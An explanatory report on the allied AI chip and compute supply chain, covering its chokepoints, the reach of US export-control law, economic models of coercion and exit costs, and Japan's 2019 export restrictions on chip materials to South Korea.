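# Chokepoints and unequal exit costs in the AI chip and compute supply chains that allied states share

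## How AI chips are made and how export rules reach them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run artificial-intelligence models. The best known are the data-centre chips sold by the American company Nvidia. No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. American engineers design it, a Taiwanese factory makes it with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals, and South Korean memory is packaged with it. Most users rent time on the chips, usually from an American company. Nearly all the governments along this chain are treaty allies of the United States or close partners such as Taiwan, and several of them hold a step that the others cannot quickly replace. Their positions are unequal because the United States applies its export rules to goods that foreign companies make outside the country, which gives the US government a say over steps held by others.

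### From a design file to an hour of computing time

Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first describe a chip's circuit in design software, which works out where billions of transistors should go and checks that the chip will work once manufactured. They can also license finished blocks, such as a processor core from the British company Arm, and place them inside a larger design.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. For the most advanced AI chips, this is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, and coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, a speciality of Japanese suppliers. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto the coating. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). An older type uses deep ultraviolet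 light (DUV). Other tools etch the pattern into the wafer, add thin films and inspect it for defects. The foundry repeats this cycle layer by layer over months.

On its own, a processor of this kind would be idle much of the time because data would reach it too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, solves this problem. A step called advanced packaging joins the two into one part. Contract manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, mount these packages in servers. An operator installs thousands of the servers in a data centre, and a cloud provider rents out the computing power, or compute, to customers who may be on another continent.

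The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts market shares for most of these steps on one scale. The table uses those figures, which describe the 2025 market as it appeared in July 2026. A dash means no figure.

| Step | Leading countries and companies | Share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | United States (Synopsys, Cadence); German-owned Siemens EDA | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 |
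| Licensed designs | United Kingdom (Arm) | – | – |
| Silicon wafers | Japan (Shin-Etsu, Sumco), then Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | 90% (top five firms) | – |
| Process chemicals | Japan | – | – |
| Chipmaking tools of all kinds | United States (Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA), Netherlands (ASML), Japan (Tokyo Electron) | 70% (top five firms) | – |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands (ASML) | 100% | about 10,000 |
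| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC) | 92% (older figure) | – |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung), United States (Micron) | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan (TSMC) | 90% | 8,100 |
| AI chips as sold | United States (Nvidia) | 86% | – |
| Servers | Taiwan (Foxconn, Quanta) | – | – |
| Cloud services | United States (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 |

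Some of these numbers are less reliable than they look. Akimitsu takes Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication from a 2021 study, so the figure is a poor guide to what has changed since TSMC began building advanced factories abroad. The cloud figure uses revenue as a proxy for installed machines, which nobody outside the companies can count. The scale does not fit data centres because their scarce input is electricity, and a new American power plant typically waits about five years for a connection to the grid.

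The last column is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the measure competition authorities use. It squares each participant's share of the market and adds up the results:

$$HHI = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of participant $i$ as a fraction of one. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which comes to about seven for cloud services, a little over two for memory and barely more than one for packaging. The index also lets a reader recover shares that the table leaves out. In memory, the largest of the three suppliers has 57%, which contributes 3,249 of the 4,174 points. The remaining 925 points fit only if the other two firms hold about 22% and 21%.

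These scores measure concentration by firm, but a government that fears being cut off has more reason to measure it by country. Cloud services score 1,410 by firm, which looks fairly competitive, but at least 3,969 by country, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63% of the market and all operate under American law. Memory rises from 4,174 to about 6,600, since two of its three suppliers are South Korean. Akimitsu found an even wider gap among developers of AI models, where the index is close to 500 by firm and above 5,000 by country.

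High concentration matters more because a dominant supplier can cut off an input as well as raise its price. Akimitsu shows why the price often matters little. If an input accounts for a share $\theta$ of a product's cost, a one per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta$ per cent. When an input makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold price rise adds less than one per cent to the total, but the chip can't be made without the input. Gallium, a metal used in some semiconductors, is such an input. China produces about 99% of the primary supply, put exports under licence in 2023 and banned shipments to the United States in 2024. The argument is weaker for memory and fabrication, which make up a large part of an AI chip's cost, so buyers there have to worry about price as well as supply.

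### Chokepoints, exit costs and two kinds of dependence

A step in the chain needs more than a large market share to be usable as a weapon. In *How to Fight an Economic War*, published in Foreign Affairs, Edward Fishman (2026), a former US sanctions official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says a true chokepoint has three features. One country, or a coalition of close allies, has a dominant share of the market, in practice near 90%. Buyers have no short-term substitute. And the holder can use its position to seriously harm the target while suffering little harm itself.

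Medical masks don't meet the chokepoint criterion on substitutes, because other suppliers can replace them fairly quickly. In January 2020 the United States bought about three quarters of its masks from China, and shelves emptied when Beijing kept supplies at home, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths meet all three criteria. China earned roughly $3.4 billion from exporting rare-earth elements and magnets in 2024, while US government researchers estimate that losing 30% of the supply of neodymium alone would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. Fishman concludes that states weaponize other countries' dependence on them rather than interdependence.

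The third condition is awkward to apply among allies. A Dutch halt to machine shipments would hurt Taiwan's factories, then Nvidia, then the cloud companies, but it would also deprive ASML of its best customers. By Fishman's standard that is hardly a usable weapon, yet a political quarrel, a war or an earthquake could still stop the supply. For relations among allies, it is more useful to define a chokepoint as a step held by one country or a few, with no adequate short-term substitute, where supply can be cut off. The question of who would be hurt more can then be treated separately.

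Fishman's phrase about a coalition of close allies also obscures how control is divided among the members. Every supplier of high-bandwidth memory is South Korean or American, so together the two countries control the world's supply and hold a chokepoint against China. But each country controls only part of that supply and could withhold it, which creates a bargaining problem between them.

The members differ in exit cost, which is what a state or company loses by leaving a shared supply arrangement, or by being shut out of it, compared with staying in. The idea goes back to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977), which divided dependence into sensitivity and vulnerability. Sensitivity is the harm that arrives before anyone has had time to change policy. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after they have changed it, and it depends on what alternatives exist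 and what they cost. Two countries that import the same amount of oil may be equally sensitive to an embargo, suffering the same harm in its first weeks, but if only one can switch cheaply to another fuel, the other is more vulnerable.

Exit cost includes both the immediate shock of losing a supplier and the lasting loss, and for compute either can be large while the other is small. A data-centre operator with six months of spare chips barely notices at first when shipments stop, while a rival with no stock feels it at once. If neither can find another supplier, the spare chips only delay the loss. A company that rents from one American cloud provider may lose service the same day it is cut off, but it might be running again within weeks on another provider's machines, provided it has its data and its software does not depend on the first provider's tools.

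Keohane and Nye thought mainly about pairs of countries. In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman shifted attention to networks and to the states with legal authority over the points through which most of the traffic passes. Such a state can deny others access to the network, which they called the "chokepoint effect", or gather information from what flows through it, which they called the "panopticon effect". Their cases were the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

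The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export controls, can deny a licence or grant permission in exchange for information about the buyer's factory. One exception in BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) lets suppliers ship less sensitive equipment to certain restricted chip factories that do not make advanced chips. The supplier must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, giving the buyer's name and address, the items, the price and the expected date. It must also report the installation within 30 days and confirm every year that nobody is using the equipment for advanced production.

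Networks are also harder to leave than suppliers. A country that falls out with one trading partner can look for another, but Beaumier and Cartwright (2024), in *Cross-Network Weaponization in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, point out that there are generally few substitutes for a whole network. They divide the chip trade into four linked networks: design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips. The United States accounted for only 13% of world trade in assembled chips in 2019, yet it cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips. Beaumier and Cartwright argue that this was possible because American strength in design carries over into the trade in finished chips, which nobody can make without it.

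They rate the American position as marginal in the other three networks, including equipment, but their method may understate its position in equipment. BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American-origin tools, or foreign tools derived from American technology, are so common in chip factories that one can presume every chip has passed through at least one. A country can have a middling share of a market and still be present in every factory, and US law requires only that presence, as the next part shows.

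### Three ways US law applies to a foreign product

Governments coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, including Russia. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods, but each decides its own licences. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom, the West's Cold War export-control group, describes Wassenaar as far looser than CoCom, its predecessor. The United States has instead relied on smaller deals with chosen partners and on applying its own law abroad. The second method carries risks. When the United States applied its controls to companies in allied countries during the CoCom era, it set off political crises within its alliances.

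BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version in force in April 2026, sets out when a product is "subject to" those regulations, meaning that it falls within their jurisdiction. Whether the seller also needs an export licence (government permission to send the item to a given place or user) depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Confusing jurisdiction with the need for a licence makes US law look either broader or narrower than it is.

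There are three main routes to jurisdiction, which a hypothetical example can illustrate. Suppose a company in a European country builds an etching machine, of a type on the US list of sensitive chipmaking equipment, and sells it for $20 million. The machine contains American parts worth $3.6 million. Of these, $1.2 million worth are specialised components that would need a US licence to be shipped to China on their own, and the other $2.4 million worth are ordinary hardware that would not. The specialised components include a $50 controller chip.

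**US origin.** American goods are subject to the regulations wherever they are, and so is anything inside the United States, even in transit between two other countries. The etching machine is European, so this route would apply to it only if it entered the United States, for example if the maker flew it to a customer through an American airport. The route also applies to American spare parts that the maker keeps in its European warehouse and ships separately, which matters because the machine needs servicing for years.

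**US content.** A foreign product comes under the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, the *de minimis* threshold. For most destinations the threshold is 25%. For a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea, it is 10%. BIS's guidelines for the calculation count only those American parts that would themselves need a licence for the destination in question, so the numerator changes with the buyer:

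$$\text{controlled US share} = \frac{\text{value of US parts that would need a licence for that destination}}{\text{value of the whole product}}$$

For a sale to China, the American parts that count are worth $1.2 million of the machine's $20 million price, or 6%, well under the 25% threshold. For a sale to Iran, the embargo means almost every American part needs a license, so all $3.6 million counts. That brings the share to 18%, above the 10% threshold for Iran. The same machine is therefore subject to US law when sold to Iran but not when sold to China. The maker must do this calculation itself and, for software and technology, record its method and the sources of its prices.

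For some chipmaking equipment, though, the threshold is zero. Since December 2024 the regulations have applied to listed machines bound for China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo if they contain any American chip in the relevant categories of the control list, whatever its price. The $50 controller is therefore enough to bring the machine under the rules, regardless of the 6% calculation.

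**Foreign direct product rules.** A sale may still fall under American export rules if the American controller is replaced with one made in Taiwan or Germany, because the foreign direct product rules can cover goods made abroad. These include goods made with specified American technology or software, and goods from a foreign factory if an essential piece of its equipment, such as testing equipment, is itself a product of that technology. Each rule specifies both a product and a destination, buyer or use, and a sale must match both parts to be covered.

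Since the version of December 2024, a listed chipmaking machine also qualifies if it merely contains something from such a factory, and BIS gives a chip as its example. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan makes the replacement controller using an inspection tool based on technology that American engineers developed. The European company then puts the controller in an etching machine that a Chinese chipmaker wants to buy. The rule can apply to that machine even if it has no American parts. BIS presumes that at least one American tool has touched any given chip, so a seller whose machine contains a chip must treat it as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The seller can do so by showing that the chip came from a factory without such tools, but that kind of factory would be hard to find because chip production for this purpose includes assembly, testing and packaging as well as fabrication.

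The company's European location matters here. The 2024 rule does not require a licence for a listed machine when the exporter operates from a country on a special BIS list, or from one with equivalent controls, unless the exporter or its parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed destination. BIS explains that governments on the list belong to the multilateral control regimes and can restrict the key equipment themselves. If the maker's country is on the list, the etching machine can leave for China without an American licence even though it is subject to US law, but the maker's own government may well require a licence. A competitor in a country that is off the list and has no equivalent controls would have to apply to Washington to make the same sale.

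Like the exemption, other parts of the regulations favor countries that align their controls with American ones. A separate zero threshold covers certain lithography machines bound for advanced chip production, but it does not apply when the country of first export has put the same equipment on its own control list. BIS notes that Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September 2024, after a long dispute over ASML's sales to China. An ally can therefore avoid American licensing of its exports by adopting much the same restrictions.

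It also depends on a list that BIS writes and can change, sometimes quickly. The 2024 rule took legal effect on 2 December, and foreign companies had to comply with its main equipment controls from 31 December, a month before the public comment period closed on 31 January. A companion rule covers a wider range of equipment and originally applied to sales involving companies that BIS had named for their part in China's advanced chip production. By April 2026 the BIS text also covered any factory in China or the other embargoed destinations that makes advanced logic or working-memory chips, whether or not BIS had named it.

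Finished AI chips have their own direct product rule, which has the widest geographic reach of all such rules. It covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology or software, wherever they are bound. A processor that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan for a data centre in Europe or the Gulf is therefore subject to US law as soon as it is made, even if it never enters the United States. Whether it can be exported freely from Taiwan depends on US licensing policy towards the country that ordered it.

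## Calculating what each side loses when supply stops

US export rules let Washington threaten foreign companies and governments, but how much it can obtain that way depends on what they would lose if it carried out the threat. The economist Albert Hirschman set out the reasoning in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Two countries can both gain from trade, but if one would struggle to replace the other as a supplier or customer, its partner can ask for something in return for continuing to trade. Hirschman therefore advised small trading countries to limit the share of their trade they did with any single great power.

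Hirschman designed an index to measure such concentration, based on how a country's trade is divided among its partners, which later became known as the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. Maggiori (2026) observes in *Geoeconomics* that economists now use it widely to measure the market power of firms, and that it has lost its connection to the power of countries.

An index of trade shares can't measure how hard a partner would be to replace. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, point out that Hirschman defined dependence by how easily a partner could be replaced but measured it by existing trade flows, and that nearly everyone since has measured it the same way. Researchers have recently built models to try to calculate what each side would lose if supply stopped.

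### The most a supplier can demand

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, call the threatening country a hegemon, and they have the United States and China in mind. In their model the hegemon has no direct legal control over its foreign targets, so a target complies only if complying costs it less than refusing. Maggiori illustrates this with ASML, which buys parts from American suppliers and sells machines to Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC. The US government demands that ASML stop its Chinese sales and threatens to impose a foreign direct product rule if it refuses. ASML complies if

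$$V(\text{demand met, no new rule}) \geq V(\text{demand refused, rule imposed})$$

where $V$ is the value of its business in each case.

Suppose a smaller toolmaker earns $100 million a year now and would earn $60 million under the threatened rule. Its exit cost is the difference, $40 million. It would give up its Chinese sales to avoid the penalty if they brought in $25 million of profit, but not if they brought in $45 million. The threat works only if complying costs the toolmaker no more than $40 million.

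A hegemon can raise that ceiling by combining threats. If Washington can also cut the toolmaker off from dollar payments, the toolmaker would lose more by refusing, even though the demand still concerns only sales to China. Clayton and colleagues regard this ability to coordinate threats across unrelated dealings as the source of a hegemon's power.

The assumption that targets are small companies, so that punishing any one of them barely affects the rest of the economy, fits ASML badly. Cutting off its American parts would also delay the machines that TSMC needs to make chips for Nvidia, so the United States would bear some of the losses if it carried out its threat.

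### How the loss grows with the share withheld

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the ceiling into something that trade statistics can measure. Suppose a country buys one type of input from several foreign suppliers, and a hegemon controls a share $w$ of that spending. If the hegemon withholds its supply, the price of the basket of foreign inputs rises by a factor of

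$$\left(\frac{1}{1-w}\right)^{\frac{1}{s-1}}$$

Here $s$, which must be greater than one, measures how easily buyers can substitute one supplier's input for another's. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others, buyers cut the quantity they buy from it by about $s$% relative to the others.

The calculation treats the buyer as a small country, so the remaining suppliers go on selling to it at the old prices. The buyer's cost of getting the same use from its purchases still rises, because it must make do with versions that suit it less well. The formula comes from the standard price index for imperfect substitutes, in which the price level $P$ satisfies $P^{1-s} = \sum_k a_k p_k^{1-s}$, with $p_k$ the price of supplier $k$'s version and $a_k$ its weight. Each supplier's share of spending equals its share of that sum. Removing suppliers with a combined share $w$ of spending leaves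 $1-w$ of the sum, and solving for the new $P$ gives the expression above.

The table shows how many times the original price the buyer would then pay.

| Share withheld ($w$) | $s = 1.78$ | $s = 2$ | $s = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 11 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 19 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 47 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 367 | 100 | 2.5 |

These are illustrations, not estimates for chips. The paper uses 1.78 for financial services and 6 for all other goods and services combined, while 2 makes the arithmetic easy. With $s = 2$, the price doubles when the hegemon withholds half the supply, rises tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. When a supplier's share grows from 90% to 99%, its score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index rises by only about a fifth, from 8,100 to 9,801, but its power to raise the buyer's costs grows tenfold.

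In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) write that a target has almost no viable alternatives when a hegemon controls 95% of the market, but has meaningful ones when it controls 85%. They use this to argue that even an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market can blunt a hegemon's threats. The strength of the claim depends on $s$, which measures how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Moving from 85% to 95% triples the price when $s = 2$ but raises it by only about a quarter when $s = 6$, so a large market share gives little leverage if buyers can easily switch.

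For a complete monopoly ($w = 1$), the formula gives an infinite price, which means only that the buyer must do without foreign supply. Clayton and colleagues assume that $w$ stays below one, but ASML's position in EUV machines corresponds to exactly $w = 1$.

Two further things determine how much a price rise hurts. One is home production. Take $s = 6$ and $w = 0.9$, and suppose that half the buyer's spending already goes to domestic suppliers. Under the authors' assumption that home products are a rather poor replacement for foreign ones, the overall price of the input rises about 1.2 times, compared with 1.6 times for a buyer with no suppliers at home. The other is how much the buyer spends on the input. Maggiori gives a simplified version that leaves home production out:

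$$\text{loss} \propto \Omega \times \frac{1}{s-1} \times \ln\left(\frac{1}{1-w}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ is the input's share of total spending.

That last term makes the formula understate the loss of cheap but essential materials such as gallium. Suppose an input takes a thousandth of a company's spending, $s$ is 2, and a hegemon withholds 99% of the supply. With Clayton and colleagues' setting for returns to scale, the company's calculated profits fall by less than 2%, but a chipmaker that cannot work without the material would stop production. The difference arises because their main estimates assume that companies can shift fairly easily between different kinds of input, such as from materials to labor-saving services. Their fuller formula can make such shifts harder, as it would need to for chips.

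### When two suppliers act together

The same curve shows why a coalition can lose most of its leverage when one member leaves. Suppose country A supplies 50% of an input, country B 40% and outsiders 10%, with $s = 2$. If A and B both stop selling, the buyer's price rises tenfold. If only A stops, the price doubles, and if only B stops, it rises to about 1.7 times its original level.

Because the buyer's loss depends on the logarithm of the price rise, B's departure removes about 70% of the coalition's leverage, even though B provides only 40% of the supply. A's departure would remove 78%. Each can fairly say that the coalition would be weak without it, so there is no obvious way to divide the costs of a joint embargo. Whether B can use this position depends on its own exit cost, which the formula doesn't cover.

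The example also assumes that B and the outsiders can sell the buyer as much as it wants at the old price. A chip factory already running at full capacity can't do that. Until B adds capacity, A's withdrawal could hurt the buyer more than the doubling suggests, especially if the buyer is as large as China.

### What the trade data show

Clayton and colleagues applied their measure to 2019 data on trade and domestic production. They chose a pre-pandemic year because many later figures were not yet available or were likely to be heavily revised. For each target country, they calculated the loss from a cut-off by the United States or China alone, and then by a coalition around each. The American coalition includes the euro area, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Chinese coalition consists of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

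Almost all Chinese power came from goods. Finance was an important source of American power, and an even more important one for the American coalition, which controlled over 80% or 90% of the foreign financial services that many countries bought. The main alternatives outside the coalition were Singapore and offshore centres such as Bermuda. The paper concludes that the coalition would gain considerable power if Singapore joined, for the same reason that it would lose so much if a large member left.

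Their figures can't show how much power the United States has over its partners in AI chips. The main estimates divide each economy into only two bundles, finance and everything else, so they group lithography machines with furniture. The authors acknowledge that this can hide control over narrower inputs, such as rare earths. They also leave out indirect effects through supply chains outside the coalition, such as the Chinese content of goods that Vietnam exports.

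The coalition estimates also assume that every member joins the embargo. South Korea is one of the targets when the United States acts alone, but in the coalition version it helps impose the embargo. The estimates do not account for what Washington would have to offer or threaten to get South Korea to join.

The model calculates the loss after buyers have rearranged all their purchases, so it describes the medium run. In Keohane and Nye's terms, it measures vulnerability but leaves out sensitivity, the harm in the first weeks or months.

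### The cost of a sudden break

Bhattathiripad and Veetil model the short run. They take a 2022 table of trade between 50 industries in 80 economies and cut all trade, in both directions, between each pair of economies in turn, which gives 3,160 cases. Prices stay fixed, so a buyer that loses a supplier cannot outbid other customers for a new one. It turns instead to its existing suppliers, in proportion to what it bought from each. They assume that 10% of the banned trade continues despite the ban and that 30% of the rest is never redirected to a new partner.

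Shortages then spread because producers need their inputs in roughly fixed proportions. If a factory uses two inputs of equal value and loses half of one, the remaining inputs count as two thirds of the original bundle in the model, whereas a simple average would give three quarters. The factory fills fewer orders, which leaves its customers short, and the calculation continues until output settles at a lower level.

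The table gives the resulting losses for some American allies and partners, as a share of each country's own gross output.

| Trade break | Loss to first country | Loss to second country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and United States | 9.3% | 1.0% | 9 |
| Ireland and United States | 8.0% | 0.24% | 33 |
| South Korea and United States | 3.26% | 0.20% | 16 |
| United Kingdom and United States | 2.41% | 0.26% | 9 |
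| Japan and United States | 1.91% | 0.24% | 8 |
| Germany and United States | 1.86% | 0.26% | 7 |
| Taiwan and China | 7.43% | 0.63% | 12 |
| South Korea and China | 5.55% | 0.86% | 6 |
| Japan and China | 2.57% | 0.89% | 3 |

The United States loses proportionally less than its partner in all 79 of its relationships. Across all pairs, the median ratio between the larger and smaller loss is 4.4. The size of these losses rises almost in proportion to the assumed share of trade that finds no new partner. The finding about which side loses more is much firmer, since at least 99% of pairs kept the same stronger side across the 13 settings tested.

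South Korea and Japan would each lose more from a break with China than from a break with the United States. Based on these losses alone, Washington could not make either country give up all its Chinese trade by threatening to end all American trade, because the country would lose more by complying than by refusing. Actual demands are far narrower, often covering a few types of machine or chip, and neither loss includes the value of American military protection. But the comparison shows why an ally's dealings with China affect what the United States can ask of it.

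Bhattathiripad and Veetil also count the loss of customers, which the price formula leaves out. About two thirds of Taiwan's loss in a break with China comes from goods it can't sell to other buyers. Losing customers is the more relevant part of exit cost for a company like ASML, whose main worry about export controls is lost sales.

Their low American figures need careful interpretation when applied to AI. The same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy, so size alone makes the ratios favour the United States. The model also treats goods from the same industry as interchangeable. If South Korean memory stopped arriving, American buyers in the model could replace some of it with other electronics, but in reality no other electronics can replace high-bandwidth memory. A loss of 0.20% of national output could still include a halt in AI server production.

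### A company's loss and its country's

In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask when a hegemon does better to pressure a company and when to pressure a government. They note that to keep lithography tools out of China, the United States could pressure ASML directly or pressure the Dutch government to restrict ASML's exports. The choice matters because a company deciding whether to give in counts only its own costs, while a government also counts the costs to everyone else in the country.

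An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. Suppose an industry of many small companies uses both American and Chinese equipment. The American equipment earns the industry a profit of 6. The Chinese equipment earns it 10 while every company uses it, because trained staff and spare parts are then easy to find, but it would earn only 4 if the other companies dropped it. Washington tells each company to give up the Chinese equipment or lose the American. A company that expects the others to comply gives in, because its share of 6 is larger than its share of 4. Their government refuses, because the industry as a whole would lose 10 to keep 6. The decisions differ because each company ignores how its own compliance makes the Chinese equipment less profitable for the others.

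Pressing the government has a different advantage, because Washington can then threaten several industries at once. Suppose American equipment earns the first industry only 3, and a second industry that depends on it entirely earns 8. Companies in the first industry would now rather lose their American equipment than give up all their Chinese equipment, since they would lose 3 instead of 4. The most Washington could get from them is a cut of three quarters. But the government stands to lose 3 plus 8, or 11, which is more than the 10 that Chinese equipment brings in, so it agrees to a complete ban on Chinese equipment in the first industry.

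ASML doesn't fit this model neatly either. As one large company, it would notice much of the effect that its decisions have on its own market, but it would have little reason to count lost tax revenue, Chinese retaliation against other Dutch companies or the government's loss of control over its own export policy. The model also overstates governments' freedom. It assumes that they can direct their companies at will and that, when Washington presses those companies, their government has done nothing in advance to protect them.

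Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that hegemons press both in practice. Maggiori and other researchers used language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports for signs of such pressure. They found that documents on ASML from 2021 to 2025 named both the United States and the Netherlands as sources of the controls, and described lower sales to China as the company's response.

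The argument can also apply with European countries in place of the companies and the European Union in place of the government. A member state that negotiates alone may accept terms that the Union would refuse, because it ignores how its compliance affects its neighbours' alternatives. Negotiating as a bloc would correct that, but it would also let the United States use one member's dependence to obtain concessions from another.

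## South Korean memory chips, Japanese materials and US permits

South Korea supplies most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, but its factories need chemicals from Japan and machines built with American technology. Both allies have restricted these supplies. Japan tightened export licensing on three chip materials in July 2019, and economists have since measured the effects. In 2025 the United States withdrew a standing permission that had let Samsung and SK Hynix equip their factories in China, and the dispute over this was still unresolved in December 2026.

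### Japan's licensing rules of July 2019

On 1 July 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced new rules for exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chip factories use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean wafers. Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Fluorinated polyimide is a tough, transparent film used mainly in screens.

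The rules did not ban any sales, but from 4 July they required individual licences for the three materials, as the trade-law journal WorldECR reported. Before that, a Japanese exporter's bulk licence could cover many shipments. Now the exporter had to give METI details of the end user, the product and the technology for each contract, and METI could refuse. Japan also took South Korea off its list of trusted export destinations, a change that the accountancy firm EY (2019) dated to 28 August.

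METI said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of the materials, which can have military uses. News media reported that Japan was instead responding to South Korea's Supreme Court, which in 2018 had ordered several Japanese companies to pay compensation for forced labour during the Second World War, when Japan ruled Korea. Japan's government protested that a 1965 treaty had already settled the matter.

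The main study of the effects is Makioka and Zhang's *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade* (2024). They compared Japanese exports of the three materials to South Korea with Japanese exports of the same materials to other countries and with exports of related chemicals. To judge whether a change could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time as if the controls had applied to some other product or destination.

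| Material | Japan's share of South Korean imports, 2018 | Other main sources | Japanese exports to South Korea, third quarter of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | China 63%, Taiwan 4% | down 96.8% |
| Photoresist | 88% | United States 7%, China 3% | no clear change |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | United States 26%, China 25%, Germany 13% | no clear change |

Hydrogen fluoride was the material that nearly stopped arriving. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan shipped 479 tons of it to South Korea in July, 83.7% less than in June. Judged by import shares alone, photoresist would have seemed the greater danger. In the price formula of Clayton and colleagues, with $s = 2$, losing a supplier with 88% of the market raises a buyer's costs about eightfold, while losing one with 32% raises them by about half.

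The difference came largely from how METI used its licences. Officials examined applications for hydrogen fluoride more strictly because it can also be used to make chemical weapons. They had already approved two photoresist shipments by the time they allowed the first hydrogen fluoride shipment in late August (Kim 2019, *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*). In December METI let exporters return to three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales but kept the other two materials restricted (Shilov 2019, *Japan Partly Removes Restrictions on Photoresists Exports to South Korea*).

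Customs statistics also make it hard to tell what South Korea depended on. Japan's photoresist controls mainly covered the type used with EUV machines, which made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight. This type costs roughly $3,500 to $4,400 a kilogram, while South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan averaged about $150 a kilogram in 2018. At those prices, 1% of the weight could account for about a quarter of the value. Even a complete halt in EUV photoresist shipments might therefore have been hard to see in the data for the whole category.

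The hydrogen fluoride figures, by contrast, make Japan look easier to replace than it is. South Korea bought twice as much from China as from Japan, at almost the same average price, but the average does not show differences in purity. Chipmaking needs extremely pure hydrogen fluoride, and a supplier of the ordinary grade cannot quickly switch to making it.

The controls' effect on chip production is harder to determine. Makioka and Zhang measured chip exports and found that the quantity fell relative to South Korea's other exports in the last quarter of 2019, while prices held steady. Worldwide demand for memory was also weak in the second half of that year, and their method could not separate its effect from that of the controls.

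Makioka and Zhang found a sharper fall in purchases of chipmaking machines. In the third quarter of 2019, imports from the Netherlands were 98.6% lower than the comparison implied, and those from Germany were 97.4% lower. They suggest that South Korean companies delayed buying machines because they might not have the chemicals to run them. That is plausible, but a few expensive machines arriving a quarter early or late can also change such figures a lot.

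### New suppliers and old suppliers at new addresses

South Korea responded in August 2019 by naming 100 strategic products, including the three materials, and promising 7.8 trillion won over seven years to support domestic production. It extended the list to 338 products in July 2020. By January 2020 the South Korean company Soulbrain could make high-purity hydrogen fluoride in volume, and that September Samsung announced it had begun using domestic supplies in part of its production.

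This was real substitution, since the new suppliers were South Korean companies operating in South Korea. Makioka and Zhang found that average sales at four of them were 38.7% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and that investment roughly tripled between 2019 and 2020. Sales had been growing before the dispute, so the investment figure is better evidence of a response. One of the four, ENF Technology, had previously imported hydrogen fluoride from Morita Chemical Industries of Japan.

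Imports of hydrogen fluoride from the United States and Taiwan also jumped after July 2019, although they had begun to change before then. Customs records show where a shipment came from but not who owned the factory, so they don't show how much of this trade was independent of Japanese companies.

In the third quarter of 2019, the value of South Korea's photoresist imports from Belgium rose to about ten times the level expected from the comparison. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram, which suggests that buyers had switched from ordinary photoresist to the EUV type. News media reported that Samsung was buying from a joint venture in Belgium between imec, a Belgian research institute, and JSR, a Japanese chemical company.

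Samsung had therefore moved its purchases out of Japan but kept its Japanese supplier, JSR. This protected it against METI, because shipments from Belgium did not need a Japanese export licence, but protected it less against problems at JSR itself, such as a technical failure or a decision to serve other customers first.

Japanese companies also moved production to South Korea to keep their customers. Makioka and Zhang followed four Japanese chemical makers with South Korean subsidiaries. The subsidiaries' average sales were 55.7% higher in 2019–2021 than in 2016–2018, and the subsidiaries doubled their capital investment in 2019. The parent companies' sales in Japan fell by 2.6%, 2.3% and 10.3% in three successive years, or about 15% in total. This is weak evidence that the controls caused the decline, because the study
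 covers only four companies and has no control group. But the decline is consistent with the fear, held by companies such as ASML, that customers who find another source because of export controls may not return.

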